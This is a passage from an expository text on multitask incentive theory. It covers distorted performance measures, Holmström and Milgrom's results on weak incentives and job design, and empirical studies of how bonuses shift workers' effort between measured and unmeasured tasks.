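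In this example, a distorted indicator can even serve the principal better than a perfectly aligned one with the same signal-to-noise ratio. Budde finds that this happens if the agent is sufficiently averse to risk, because rewarding two tasks that help each other draws out more effort relative to the risk it imposes on the agent. Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics, and the Trade-Off*, proves that aligned indicators are sure to beat equally noisy distorted ones only when all tasks are independent and equally burdensome to the agent. Real jobs rarely meet these conditions, so a principal also needs to know how burdensome the agent finds each task.

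### Why past correlation is a poor guide

Gibbons credits Baker with showing why the indicator that has followed the goal most closely in the past can be the wrong one to choose. Suppose each quantity also includes a shock, so that the goal is f·a + ε and the indicator is g·a + φ. An agent on a flat salary does much the same thing every month, so nearly all the variation in the records comes from ε and φ. If the same events drive both shocks, the goal and the indicator will rise and fall together, whatever f and g are.

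Gibbons compares a division's accounting earnings with its firm's stock price. Both rise in a boom and fall in a recession, so they may be highly correlated. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, while the stock price also reflects long-run ones. A manager whose pay depends on earnings has a reason to neglect the long run, and the correlation does not reveal this.

Suppose that at the garage a shared shock with variance 9 affects both revenue and the goal, and that each also has separate noise with variance 1. Their correlation is then 0.9. An owner impressed by this figure might set the commission at 1, which would produce the surplus of −1.5 in the table. The correlation would still be 0.9, because the mechanic's new habits would change the average levels of revenue and the goal but not how they vary from month to month. The owner therefore couldn't detect the problem by checking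 whether the correlation had fallen.

An indicator with no past correlation with the goal can be a much better target than revenue. Suppose an inspector counts the needed repairs, so that g is (1, 0), but makes errors unrelated to the garage's fortunes. If the mechanic earned a flat salary, the count would be uncorrelated with the goal. Yet a risk-neutral mechanic who earned 1 per unit of the count would produce the full surplus of 0.5. With a risk-averse mechanic, the surplus would be 0.5/(1 + r s²), which is more than revenue could yield if r s² is below 4.

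An indicator is a good basis for pay if the agent's actions affect it and the goal in similar ways. In Baker's 1992 formula, ρ is the correlation between the marginal effects of effort on the indicator and on the goal. This correlation can be negative even when the indicator and the goal have always moved together.

Marginal effects are hard to learn from records made under a flat salary. Suppose some salaried mechanics do more needed repairs than others, and none sells needless ones. Each extra repair then raises revenue and the goal by the same amount, so revenue looks perfectly aligned with the goal. Selling needless repairs would ruin revenue as an indicator, but the data contain no such sales because nobody has yet had a reason to make them.

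Like Campbell, Baker used school tests as an example of an indicator that becomes less informative once pay depends on it, according to *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006). Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that teachers may teach to the test even without a bonus, because good scores can make a teacher look talented and lead to a raise later, or decide which classes she gets. Scores from before a bonus scheme may therefore already contain some of the distortion that people expect the scheme to cause.

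### When more indicators help

With several indicators, the principal can set a rate for each, and the agent responds to their weighted sum. This removes all distortion if some weighted sum of the indicators responds to every action in the same proportions as the goal does.

The garage could add a precise count of needless repairs, for which g is (0, 1). The owner then pays the mechanic 1 per unit of revenue and deducts 2 for each needless repair. Selling a needless repair now earns the mechanic nothing, so she does one unit of needed repairs and no needless ones, and the surplus rises from 0.1 to the full 0.5. The count is useful, even though it doesn't measure the goal, because it measures only the action that made revenue misleading.

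If the count is noisy, the owner must rely on it less. If revenue carries no risk for the mechanic but r s² for the count is 1, the best contract pays her a third of a unit per unit of revenue and deducts a third for each needless repair, and the surplus is only 0.17. A perfectly precise count may be no better if the mechanic can evade it. When hiding a needless repair takes as much effort as selling one, the best rates and the surplus are the same as with the noisy count, and the mechanic spends a third of her effort on concealment.

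Some additional indicators cannot reduce distortion. If profit on repairs responds to the two kinds of work in the same 1-to-2 ratio as revenue, no mixture of profit and revenue would change how the mechanic divides her effort. Adding profit could still make a risk-averse mechanic's pay steadier by averaging out luck. If luck does not affect her pay for revenue, adding profit only makes her pay noisier.

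Some firms use a balanced scorecard, a set of financial and other measures meant to cover everything that matters to their strategy. Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, calls a set balanced if no action can change one measure without also affecting either another measure or the goal. He proves that a balanced set can lead a risk-neutral agent to take the best possible actions. Robert Kaplan and David Norton, who devised the scorecard, worried that a formula would reward managers who met only a few of its objectives. In Budde's model, a firm that sets the weights correctly rewards such managers only by luck.

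The result holds only if the firm can write every measure into the contract. If none of the measures is redundant, a contract that leaves out even one can't induce the best actions. The measures that are hardest to put into a contract, such as those based on customer surveys, are often the ones firms added to correct for flaws in the financial figures.

Chaigneau and colleagues extend Baker's 1992 model to two indicators of unequal quality. A manager divides a firm's resources between profit, which the firm measures well, and social impact, which it measures badly. The manager also knows more than the firm about what each investment would achieve. Strong rewards for profit alone lead her to spend too little on impact. Raising the reward for impact leads her to choose investments that raise the impact score but may do no good. Lowering the reward for profit gives her less reason to act on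 what she knows about profitable investments. The firm does best by hiring a manager who cares more about impact than it does and rewarding her strongly for profit. On average, her preference for impact offsets the bias toward profit that the reward creates, and she divides the resources as the firm wants.

Even when the right measures are available, the best weights aren't obvious. *Balancing Performance Measures* (Datar, Kulp and Lambert, 2001) shows that the best weights trade alignment against risk, and that an indicator doesn't always deserve more weight when it becomes more sensitive to the agent's actions. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (Gibbs and colleagues, 2004) examined the contracts of car-dealership managers, with data on how risky, distorted and open to manipulation each measure was. Firms appeared to base the main bonus on the measure that did best on these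 three properties, and to use other measures to balance the incentives it created.

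## When weak incentives are best, and what can replace them

Homeowners rarely pay a builder extra for finishing a renovation on time, even though delays are common and can be very disruptive. Commercial building contracts often include such a bonus, so homeowners could presumably offer one too. Holmström and Milgrom think the difference is that commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work, while homeowners mostly can't. Their model of the homeowner's problem gives conditions under which it is best to offer no incentive.

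### The home contractor

A contractor divides her time between speed (finishing on schedule), which is easy to measure, and care (things like courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice), which isn't. As in most of their paper, Holmström and Milgrom treat the two as perfect substitutes and assume the contractor will happily work some number of hours, say eight a day, without an incentive. Here they also assume that a job done without care is worthless to the homeowner, however fast it is.

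Under a flat fee, the contractor works her eight hours and doesn't mind how she divides them, so she is willing to divide them as the homeowner asks.

If the homeowner adds a bonus for speed, every hour of care costs the contractor money, so she drops care entirely and the job is worth nothing. She may work longer hours than before, but the extra hours only add to the cost.

If the homeowner instead charges the contractor for speed, the contractor spends no time on it and works less than eight hours, all on care. Under a flat fee, the homeowner could have asked for eight hours of care, which would be worth more and which the contractor would prefer.

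So the flat fee is best, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk and the homeowner can measure speed perfectly. This is Holmström and Milgrom's Proposition 1.

The result is fragile, because it depends on a contractor who would abandon care for a bonus of one cent. Real tasks are rarely perfect substitutes. In the earlier teaching example, where a unit of basic skills displaced half a unit of other teaching, the best pay for test scores was 0.5, not zero. Holmström and Milgrom also mention that the clause may instead be missing because homeowners often change the design partway through, and a deadline set at the start would no longer apply.

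### What a flat fee costs

Weak incentives reduce effort. Suppose the contractor's cost is ½(T − 1)², where T is her total effort, and the job is worth 2√(t₁t₂), where t₁ is effort on care and t₂ is effort on speed. The job's value equals her total effort if she divides it evenly, and zero if she neglects either task entirely. In the third row of the table, the homeowner has a noisy measure of care, with r s² equal to 1, and all the other measures in the table are exact.

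| What the homeowner rewards | Total effort | Value of the job | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (flat fee) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Speed only, at 0.5 per unit | 1.5 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Speed and a noisy measure of care, at 0.5 each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Speed and an exact measure of care, at 1 each | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

The flat fee is better than a bonus for speed alone, but it gets the homeowner only half the effort she would get if she could measure everything. Even a noisy measure of care recovers half of the lost surplus. Proposition 1 is therefore a reason to look for better measures of care, not to abolish measurement. It is also no argument against measuring results without basing pay on them. A school district that doesn't pay teachers by test scores may still need the scores to find out which children can't read.

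### Employees and owners

A principal can protect work that nobody can measure by paying the agent a flat wage or by letting the agent own whatever that work improves. Holmström and Milgrom's Proposition 2 compares the two arrangements.

The manager of a fast-food store divides her effort between selling today and looking after the store's long-term value, through upkeep and customers' goodwill. The company can count sales but can't measure changes in the store's value. Suppose t₁ units of effort on sales earn 2√t₁, t₂ units on upkeep add 2√t₂ to the store's value, and the manager's cost of effort is the same as the contractor's.

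If the company owns the store and pays a salary, the manager puts half a unit into each task and the surplus is 2.83. Any commission on sales would lead her to abandon upkeep, and the surplus would be at most 2.36. The best pay for an employee is therefore a fixed salary.

If the manager owns the store, she gains from its upkeep. A salary would now lead her to neglect sales, so she needs a strong incentive to sell. If she keeps everything she sells and sales carry no risk, she puts a full unit into each task, and the surplus is 3.5 minus the cost to her of the risk in the store's value. The company does better to employ her only if that risk costs her more than 0.67.

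Holmström and Milgrom prove the general result for cases in which it matters that the agent does both tasks. An employee gets a fixed wage, and an owner gets a high-powered incentive whenever ownership is the better arrangement. Noisier measures and greater risk aversion favour employment.

The fast-food industry fits this contrast in pay. When Holmström and Milgrom were writing, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their stores and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales, so they kept at least 90% of each extra sale, before costs. Managers of company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentive based on sales or profit, though the two kinds of store were otherwise very similar.

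Makers of electronic components can employ their own salespeople or use independent representatives, and many do both. Anderson and Schmittlein (1984), in *Integration of the Sales Force*, found that firms were more likely to employ salespeople when their performance was hard to evaluate. Anderson's companion study, *The Salesperson as Outside Agent or Employee*, covered 159 American sales districts of 13 manufacturers. According to Holmström and Milgrom, it found that employed salespeople were also more common where non-selling work, such as promoting new products, mattered more.

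Both studies were designed to test a different theory, that firms bring work in-house partly to protect investments that are worth little outside one business relationship. Holmström and Milgrom stress that difficulty of measurement was the best predictor and that most of the other theory's variables were insignificant. But Anderson and Schmittlein report in their own summary that these investments mattered too. The evidence is consistent with multitask theory but doesn't rule out the other theory.

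### Why riskier work often has stronger incentives

The theory's predictions about risk have done worse. The one-task formula and the denominator of equation (7) both imply weaker incentives for a noisier indicator. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) collected studies that tested whether incentives are weaker where there is more risk. Of 11 studies of executives, three found weaker incentives with more risk, three found stronger ones and five found no relationship. All three studies of sharecropping found that farmers kept a larger share of the output where returns were more variable. Of five studies of franchising and sales forces, three found that firms in riskier settings relied more on franchisees, and two, including Anderson and Schmittlein's, found no relationship.

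Prendergast's explanation is that uncertainty also affects how many decisions an employer leaves to the worker. He imagines a construction company with projects in Canada, where it knows how to do business, and in Armenia, where it doesn't. In Canada, headquarters can tell the manager what to do and check that she does it, so it pays her a salary with a small bonus. In Armenia, headquarters has little idea what the manager should do, so it leaves the decisions to her and ties her pay to the project's profit to give her a reason to choose well.

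In Prendergast's simplest model, a manager can work on either of two projects. The employer thinks they are equally good, but the manager knows what each is worth. If their values are independent and follow the same bell curve, the better project is worth on average 0.56 standard deviations more than one chosen at random. Suppose that paying for output costs the employer $50,000 more than monitoring effort. If the standard deviation is $20,000, letting the manager choose gains only about $11,000, so the employer should pick a project and monitor the work. If the standard deviation is $200,000, the gain is about $113,000, and paying for output is worthwhile. Everyone in this model is indifferent to risk, so it leaves out the usual reason for weaker incentives. Prendergast accepts that risk costs exist, and argues only that the value of delegation may outweigh them.

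Other explanations are possible. For example, farmers who don't mind risk may both choose the riskier crops and accept a larger share of the output.

The franchising results are hard to reconcile with Proposition 2, which implies that more risk should favour employment. They don't affect Proposition 1, which doesn't depend on risk. The evidence suggests that economists should separate two kinds of uncertainty. If an indicator moves for reasons the agent can't influence, tying her pay to it exposes her to pointless risk, which is a reason to tie less of her pay to it. When conditions change in ways she understands better than her employer does, that can be a reason to tie more of her pay to results. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* gives some support to this distinction. In that survey of car-dealership managers, bonuses tended to be larger when they depended on measures that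 outside factors affected less, and also in more competitive markets, where managers have more to react to.

Multitask theory implies that complex jobs should have weak incentives, because much of the work goes unmeasured. Prendergast disagrees, pointing out that these jobs are also the hardest to direct from above, which makes paying for output more attractive. Which consideration matters more depends on whether the employer has a good overall measure of output.

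He shows that his result can reverse if indicators are easier to game in uncertain conditions. For example, a surgeon whose pay depends on her patients' death rate may avoid risky cases. Colleagues would probably notice if she turned away difficult appendectomies, but they would find it much harder to tell if she avoided difficult patients in experimental surgery. Uncertainty and distortion are both large in experimental surgery, so weak incentives may be best there.

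### Restricting other activities

Employers who can't reward a task can discourage activities that compete with it for employees' time, as many offices do by banning personal phone calls. Holmström and Milgrom assume that a firm can ban a private activity but can't limit how much time an employee spends on it, since a rule against all personal calls is easier to enforce than one limiting them to 2% of the working day.

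Suppose an hour of a clerk's work is worth $40 to her firm. Personal errands are worth $60 an hour to her at first, and this rate falls steadily by $40 for each hour she spends on them. On a salary, she runs errands until more of them would be worth nothing to her, which takes an hour and a half. The errands are worth $45 to her but cost the firm $60 of work, so the firm should ban them. On a commission of $30 an hour, she would stop after 45 minutes, when errands are worth only $30 an hour to her. They would be worth $33.75 to her in total and cost $30 of work, so the firm should allow them.

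The theory implies that people with strong incentives should have more freedom at work, and that rigid bureaucratic rules may be a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. It also predicts that people who work from home will depend more on performance pay. Holmström and Milgrom say this fits casual observation, which is fairly weak evidence. The argument also offers another explanation for the sales forces. If a firm can't measure how well someone sells its products, it may want to stop her from selling other firms' products on commission, which is easier if she is an employee.

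Bans rule out some activities that are worth more than they cost. Half an hour of errands would be worth $25 to the salaried clerk and cost the firm only $20 of work, but the firm bans all errands because she can't promise to stop there. Bans also don't help when two tasks that the employer wants compete with each other. A school that forbids teachers to take private pupils during the day still can't forbid them to teach basic skills, even when that takes time from other teaching it wants.

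### Splitting jobs

A school could, however, give basic skills to one teacher and writing and discussion to another. It could then pay the first teacher for test scores without drawing her away from anything else. Holmström and Milgrom study how to divide many small tasks between two identical workers. They find it best to give one worker all the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other all those that are hardest to measure. The worker with the measurable tasks gets stronger incentives and works harder. No task should belong to both workers, because both would bear the risk of errors in measuring it.

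In an example with two teachers who have the contractor's cost function, the value of their work is 2√(SO), where S and O are their total effort on basic skills and on other teaching. If both teach everything on a salary, the surplus is 2. If they split the work and the skills teacher earns the best rate for test scores, about 0.75, she puts in 1.75 units of effort and the surplus rises to 2.36. If the school could measure both kinds of teaching exactly, the surplus would be 3. Splitting the work yields less than that because the other teacher is still on a salary and has no incentive to do more than she would willingly do.

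Many jobs can't be divided like this. A machinist controls both how fast and how well she makes a part, so a manager can't assign speed to one person and care to another. Splitting jobs also loses any benefit from combining tasks that make each other easier, a benefit this model excludes by assumption. Holmström and Milgrom admit that the model "caricatures the problem of how jobs are constructed", because it exaggerates how freely an employer can regroup tasks.

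### Subjective evaluation

A supervisor can often recognise good work that no formula captures. If she decides bonuses, raises and promotions afterwards, employees have a reason to do that work, and she can also allow for bad luck or suspicious figures that nobody foresaw. But she may have favourites, and employees often don't trust her judgment. An employee who expects the supervisor to ignore good work has no more reason to do it than under a fixed salary.

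Car dealers combine this kind of judgment with strong formula bonuses. Gibbs and colleagues received replies from 326 dealerships. General managers who earned a main formula bonus received about $131,000 from it on average, while the average salary for the job was about $81,000. Nearly all these formulas depended on revenue or profit, and none included a measure of customer satisfaction. Owners relied on discretionary bonuses for that, and about one manager in four or five received one each year.

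The size of formula bonuses mostly fits multitask theory. Bonuses were smaller where dealers emphasized customer service more, and smaller for heads of service departments, whose dealings with customers are harder to quantify than a sale, than for other department heads. They were larger when the measure encouraged cooperation between departments. Contrary to one prediction, dealers did not put less weight on measures that made managers focus on the short term. Gibbs and colleagues speculate that dealers may want that focus.

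In the same survey, managers who missed a target tended to face worse consequences for raises, promotions and autonomy if the target used a measure that was easy to manipulate, which suggests that owners use their judgment to deter manipulation. But the other results on these informal rewards were mixed. The data are also limited. Dealers and managers returned only 18% of the questionnaires, the ratings of each measure are the managers' own opinions, and the size of a bonus reflects both how well a manager did and how strong her incentive was.

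### Hiring people who care about the unmeasured work

Some decisions can't be split between people, such as an executive's choice of how to divide a budget between profitable projects and environmental ones. The earlier model of profit and social impact suggests hiring an executive who cares more about impact than the firm does, to offset her strong incentive pay for profit. In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) calculate how far her preferences should differ from the firm's.

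The answer depends on how unequal the measures are. In the simplest version of the model, where the effects of spending on profit, impact and both indicators are equally variable, the share of the budget that she would naturally put into profit should differ from the share the firm prefers by

(ρ₂ − ρ₁) / (3c + k)

Here ρ₁ (for profit) and ρ₂ (for impact) are the correlations between what a project adds to the indicator and what it adds to the goal. The cost of departing from the preferred share is c for the executive and k for the firm.

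Suppose ρ₁ is 0.9, ρ₂ is 0.1, and c and k are both 1. A firm that wants to put half its budget into profit should then hire an executive who would naturally put in only 30%. It should set her pay rates at 0.35 for profit and 0.15 for impact, compared with 0.32 and 0.18 for an executive who shares the firm's preferences. Her preferences let the firm use a stronger incentive for profit, which it measures well, instead of Holmström and Milgrom's flat wage.

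The benefit of hiring the better-suited executive is small in this example. Incentive pay for an executive who shares the firm's preferences raises the surplus from 1 to 1.152, and hiring the better-suited executive raises it only to 1.165. There is no benefit if the executive knows nothing that the firm doesn't, if both indicators are perfect, or if both are useless. In those cases the firm should hire someone who shares its preferences.

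Chaigneau and Sahuguet apply the idea to universities and hospitals, though they don't test it there. A university that can count publications but can't tell good teaching from popular teaching should reward publications and build a culture that values teaching. A hospital should hire doctors who like to understand each case and advise patients, then reward them for short-term results. But applicants' preferences are hard to see. Pay for short-term results may also most attract doctors who already prefer the treatments that produce them, so the hospital could end up hiring the people it was trying to avoid.

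## Whether effort shifts in practice

Nobody can directly observe how much harder one task makes another, but a researcher can introduce a bonus and measure what happens to the work it doesn't cover. The theory, however, is about work that the principal can't observe. If a researcher can measure the work, the principal usually can too, and the agents know that the principal can.

### Secret inspections in Fujian

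Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, got round this problem by hiring inspectors without telling the workers. They ran their experiment between 2009 and 2012 at five firms that make clocks, alarms and GPS devices in Fujian, in south-eastern China. It covered 126 workers in nine sessions of about three days each and produced 2,272 hourly observations. The workers did simple jobs such as packing alarms or wedging parts into clock modules. Their managers counted each worker's output, but checked at most 5% of it for quality and kept no record of who had made a faulty item. The secret inspectors checked everything, in a separate room or when the workers were off duty, and recorded each worker's defects hour by hour.

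Each session began with a few hours of ordinary work. Half the workers, chosen at random, then got a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. The other half got a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. In the next round the two groups swapped. The target was on average 24% above normal output, so most workers had to speed up to earn the bonus, which was about 40% of base pay.

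Output was 16.2% higher with the bonus than with the encouraging letter, and the defect rate was 72.4% higher. The letter alone raised output by about 9% over ordinary work, and Hong and colleagues' regressions show no accompanying rise in defects. Workers could apparently speed up somewhat without getting careless, so the extra defects under the bonus seem to come from paying for speed, not just from working faster.

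The 72.4% estimate depends heavily on how the regression treats hours with no defects. Defects were rare, averaging 0.9% of all possible mistakes during ordinary work, 1.2% with the encouraging letter and 1.6% with the bonus. The rise from letter to bonus was only about a third, with a p-value of 0.060, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The 72.4% comes from a regression that compares each worker with herself and uses the logarithm of the defect rate. About a quarter of the hourly rates were zero, and zero has no logarithm, so Hong and colleagues added 0.0000001 to every rate. After this adjustment, going from no defects to a rate of 1% raises the logarithm by 11.5, while going from 1% to 2% raises it by only 0.7. If the bonus turned six in every hundred hours from defect-free to a 1% defect rate, that alone would produce almost the whole estimate.

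Hong and colleagues report that their results are robust to the size of the number they added, and that using the plain defect rate gives qualitatively the same results. The evidence that quality fell is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much it fell.

Output still rose after subtracting the extra defects. The experiment wasn't designed to settle whether the firms would have gained from a permanent bonus. If pay rose by 40% and output by 16%, labour cost per unit rose by about a fifth, before counting the cost of any faulty clocks that reached customers.

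### Workers who already had a reason to hurry

Three of the firms normally paid a flat hourly wage and the other two paid by the piece. The bonus had very different effects on the two groups.

| Usual pay | Change in output | Change in defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flat hourly wage | +29.0% | +97.0% |
| Piece rate | +3.7% | No significant change |
| All workers | +16.2% | +72.4% |

These percentages come from the 2015 version of the study. The published article, *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018), reports the same pattern. The trade-off between quantity and quality there is statistically significant only for workers on a flat wage.

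The simple cost function in the earlier teaching example would not predict this difference, because it implies that a given rise in pay always produces the same extra effort, however much the teacher already earns from test scores. Hong and colleagues get their prediction by assuming that marginal cost rises more and more steeply as people work harder. Someone on a piece rate is already working fast and would find it very unpleasant to go faster, so the same bonus gets less extra output from her and displaces less care.

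This comparison is weaker than the one between bonus and letter because the firms, not the experimenters, decided who was on a piece rate, and the two groups worked on different products. Hong and colleagues argue that the workers were still similar, because each firm's pay system suited its main products, while the experiment used minor supporting jobs that need little skill.

Piece rates may still harm quality. In the same model, a worker on a piece rate has already cut back on care before the bonus is introduced. The bonus may have done little damage in those factories because their ordinary pay had already lowered quality. Comparing their usual defect rates with those at the flat-wage firms wouldn't settle this, since packing an alarm and winding wire for a clock differ in how easily they go wrong.

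### What doctors did when fees fell

The theory also predicts that weaker pay for one task should free effort for others. Quebec tried something like this with its specialist doctors, most of whom earned a fee for each service and nothing for teaching or administration. From September 1999, many of them could switch to a mixed system for their hospital work. It paid C$300 for each half-day plus reduced fees, which averaged 41% of the old ones for services that still earned a fee.

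Dumont, Fortin and colleagues (2008), in *Physicians' Multitasking and Incentives*, followed 423 specialists who switched and 1,697 who didn't, using data from 1996 to 2000. They estimate that switching reduced doctors' billable services by 6.15% and their hours seeing patients by 2.57%. Average time per service rose by a little under 4%, and time spent on teaching and administration rose by 7.9%.

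Before the reform, the doctors who switched spent about eight hours a week on teaching and administration, and 7.9% of that is roughly 40 minutes. In the raw averages, the difference comes from teaching, which rose by 0.67 hours a week among the doctors who switched and by 0.23 among the others. Administrative work fell by about an hour and a half in both groups.

These results are all in the direction that multitask theory predicts, but the reform both cut the reward for seeing patients and began paying for hours spent teaching. Either change could have increased teaching, and the data can't show how much each contributed. Longer appointments also don't necessarily mean better care, since the measure includes time between patients and Dumont and colleagues had no information on whether patients' health improved.

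Doctors also chose whether to switch, and the vote in each hospital department had to be unanimous. Those who switched were already providing fewer services and teaching more, so comparing the two groups after the reform would exaggerate its effect. Dumont and colleagues instead compared changes in each doctor's own work, which removes any lasting difference between the groups. Their estimates still describe only the kind of doctor who wanted the new system. Doctors reported their own hours, but to a professional body with no part in setting their pay, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

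### Tasks that help each other

England has paid family doctors' practices for performance on dozens of clinical indicators since 2004. One is the percentage of patients with an underactive thyroid who have had a thyroid test in the past 15 months. In *Multitasking, Two-part Contracts, and Bunching*, Rodríguez-Lesmes and Vera-Hernández (2025) found that some of the tasks these indicators measure are complements and none are substitutes.

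Every practice in the country faced the same scheme, and every change took effect everywhere at once, so there were no practices outside the scheme for comparison. Rodríguez-Lesmes and Vera-Hernández instead used the payment schedule to find a comparison group. A practice's payment for each indicator rises with the percentage of patients treated until that percentage reaches an upper limit. Many practices therefore end up at the limit or just above it, a pattern economists call bunching.

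Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra percentage point on the thyroid indicator is worth £100 to a practice up to a limit of 90%. Points above the limit earn no money, but the doctors value the extra care at £20 a point. The first practice is at 90%, where its marginal cost is £60 a point. It has no reason to move, because another point would be worth only £20, and dropping a point would save about £60 but lose £100. The second practice has higher costs and has stopped at 85%, where its marginal cost has reached £100.

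Now the government stops paying for some other task, and both practices do less of it. If the two tasks are complements, thyroid testing becomes more costly, say by £10 a point. The first practice's cost rises to £70, still between £20 and £100, so it stays at 90%. The second's rises to £110, above the £100 reward, so it cuts back. If the tasks are substitutes, thyroid testing becomes £10 a point cheaper. The first practice stays at 90%, but the second does more testing. Practices at the limit therefore show roughly what would have happened anyway. The tasks are complements if practices below the limit fall back relative to those at it, and substitutes if they gain.

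The government made suitable changes in 2011, when it stopped paying for eight clinical tasks, made the payments for ten others smaller or harder to earn, and clearly raised rewards for only four. It left the payments for 41 indicators unchanged, and 25 of these showed bunching. Practices below the limit fell back relative to practices at it on five of the 25, and did not gain by a statistically significant amount on any. Practices just short of a limit tend to improve the next year anyway, so Rodríguez-Lesmes and Vera-Hernández measured these movements against the change from 2009 to 2010, when the payments stayed the same.

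After practices lost their payments for recording the blood glucose, blood pressure and cholesterol of patients with diabetes, they did fewer tests for an early sign of kidney disease in the same patients, although the payment for that test hadn't changed. One suggested explanation is that it takes little extra effort to examine a patient for something else when they are already at the surgery. This is plausible, but the data don't show whether practices did less of the work that no longer earned money, because the records for those indicators stopped along with the payments.

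The result gives only limited support to the claim that tasks are complements. Twenty of the 25 indicators showed no clear response. With 25 tests, one or two would probably look significant by chance, and after a correction for this, two of the five that did respond, including the kidney test, fall just short of significance. Many payments also changed at once, so an indicator's response combines their effects. A task could be a substitute for one of the others and a complement to several more.

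Time may also matter, because the data come from about seven years after the scheme began, and practices had hired more nurses by then. A doctor with a full afternoon has to drop one task to do another, but a practice that can hire a nurse may not have to. Rodríguez-Lesmes and Vera-Hernández point out that tasks can be substitutes while staff are short and become complements later. They studied only tasks that practices recorded and were paid for, which leaves out things like how long a doctor listens to a worried patient.

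### Shifts within the rewarded work

The discussion so far has used the employer's division between rewarded and unrewarded work, but agents may divide it differently. *When the Going Gets Tough, Do the Incentivized Get Going?* (2026) describes a six-week field experiment in the live-chat customer service of a very large company. The company offered a bonus for resolving cases it classed as difficult. Agents handled several cases at a time, which the company assigned at random.

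| Cases | Bonus available | Change in customer satisfaction | Change in repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All "difficult" cases | Yes | +5.8% | −3% |
| The hardest of these | Yes | −24.3% | +1.1% |
| "Easy" cases | No | +8.5% | −6.7% |

The agents seem to have concentrated on cases where they thought they could earn the bonus and neglected those that looked hopeless. More capable agents and those with heavier workloads sorted their cases more sharply. A manager who looked only at the average for difficult cases would have missed this and judged the bonus a success. In Baker's model, a teacher paid for each pupil who passes similarly helps borderline pupils more than weak ones.

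Substitution explains the easy cases less well, because they improved even though they earned no bonus. All the damage was within the rewarded category, so a researcher who checked only whether unrewarded work had suffered would have found no problem.

Effort can also shift without any bonus formula. In *Missing the forest for the trees*, Dadon and Zultan (2023) describe a laboratory experiment with 166 students that paired workers with managers, who could pay them any bonus up to a maximum. Workers had 60 seconds a round to add sets of three two-digit numbers, and the manager earned money only from correct answers. The manager then saw a single number, which was the true count of correct answers half the time and random otherwise. The random number lay between 1 and 7 in one version, and between 1 and the total number of answers, right or wrong, in the other, so a worker in the second version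 could appear more productive by entering arbitrary answers.

In the second version, a nonsense answer raised the number the manager could expect to see by 0.25, and a correct answer raised it by 0.75. But nonsense typically took about two seconds and a real attempt about seven, so nonsense raised the number slightly faster. Workers in this version gave about three more answers a round and got about 0.35 fewer right, out of roughly 4.6.

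The measured damage differed with the order of the two versions. Workers got about 0.56 more answers right when the total stopped affecting what managers saw, but only 0.13 fewer right when it started to, a drop that could easily be chance. The difference between the two orders could also be chance, so the smaller effect doesn't show that giving managers this information is harmless. Adding numbers for a minute is very different from an office job, but the experiment suggests that a supervisor who decides bonuses by her own judgment can still distort the work if her impression depends on a quantity that workers can inflate.

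### Work that somebody can see

Most workplace studies before the Fujian experiment found little or no trade-off between quantity and quality. Hong and colleagues think a major reason is that employers could observe quality. Their best comparison comes from one of their own factories, where Hossain and List had earlier offered a bonus for quantity on tasks whose quality managers could see, and quality didn't suffer. In Edward Lazear's study, workers who earned a piece rate for installing car windshields had to replace defective ones at their own cost, which gave them a reason to work carefully.

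An experiment at the *Journal of Public Economics* shows the difference within a single job. Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and Laszlo Sandor paid the journal's referees to submit their reports before a deadline, and the referees became much faster. Their advice to the editor, who knew who they were, was as good as before, but their comments to the papers' authors, who didn't know, got slightly shorter.

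Workers may therefore not neglect an unpaid task if the principal can observe it. A worker in a long-term job can expect careless work to count against her eventually, even if no contract mentions it. Hong and colleagues suggest that principals who can't reward every part of a job should at least try to observe the rest, and perhaps publish what they find.

Some results fit the basic model less neatly. Dadon and Zultan describe a study by Manthei and Sliwka of a bank that gave its branch managers better performance measures. Small branches, where the same employees had to sell both loans and investment products, shifted towards investment products, although loans were more profitable and the bank was already monitoring them. Loan sales fell. Large branches, where staff specialise more, didn't have this problem, which fits Holmström and Milgrom's advice to divide jobs. By contrast, Hong and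 colleagues cite an experiment in which workers on a generous piece rate improved the quality of their work, even though they weren't paid for quality. They seem to have been returning a favour, which the basic model doesn't account for.

### What a null result can show

Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal (2010), in *Can you get what you pay for?*, studied medical groups in California, where the insurer PacifiCare announced bonuses in 2002 for reaching targets on five clinical measures, such as the rate of cervical cancer screening. A year later it joined five other insurers in a larger scheme. PacifiCare provided about 15% of the groups' revenue from insurers' fixed payments per patient, while the insurers in the larger scheme provided 60% of the groups' revenue. Mullen and colleagues compared these groups with others in the Pacific Northwest, which had no such bonuses. They also looked at clinical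 measures that the schemes rewarded less or not at all.

They found gains on some rewarded measures, and larger gains where the expected reward was larger. But they found no major improvement in quality and no notable disruption of other care.

This is weak evidence against the theory, partly because any decline in a group's unrewarded measures would have been public. PacifiCare had been publishing its groups' results since 1998, and an independent body audited the figures.

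The rewarded work also hardly changed. In PacifiCare's first scheme, an average group could earn at most about $30,000 a year for the clinical targets, and an earlier study had found a clear response only in cervical screening, which rose by about three percentage points. If each extra point of screening displaced half a point of something else, as in the earlier teaching example, the loss would be only 1.5 points. It might also be spread over many other kinds of care, so a researcher could easily miss it.

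The result is still useful to an insurer planning bonuses of that size for groups whose performance is already public, because it gives no reason to expect visible declines in the other published measures. It doesn't show that larger bonuses would be safe, or that doctors kept explaining diagnoses as carefully as before.

Two experiments with teachers' pay, one in Kenya and one in India, measured different results outside the incentive, though Hong and colleagues summarise both as raising the results that teachers were paid for without harming the others. In India, Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman paid teachers for their pupils' scores in maths and language, and also tested the pupils in science and social studies, for which the teachers earned nothing. Those scores rose too. The subjects may well be complements, since a child who reads better is easier to teach science.

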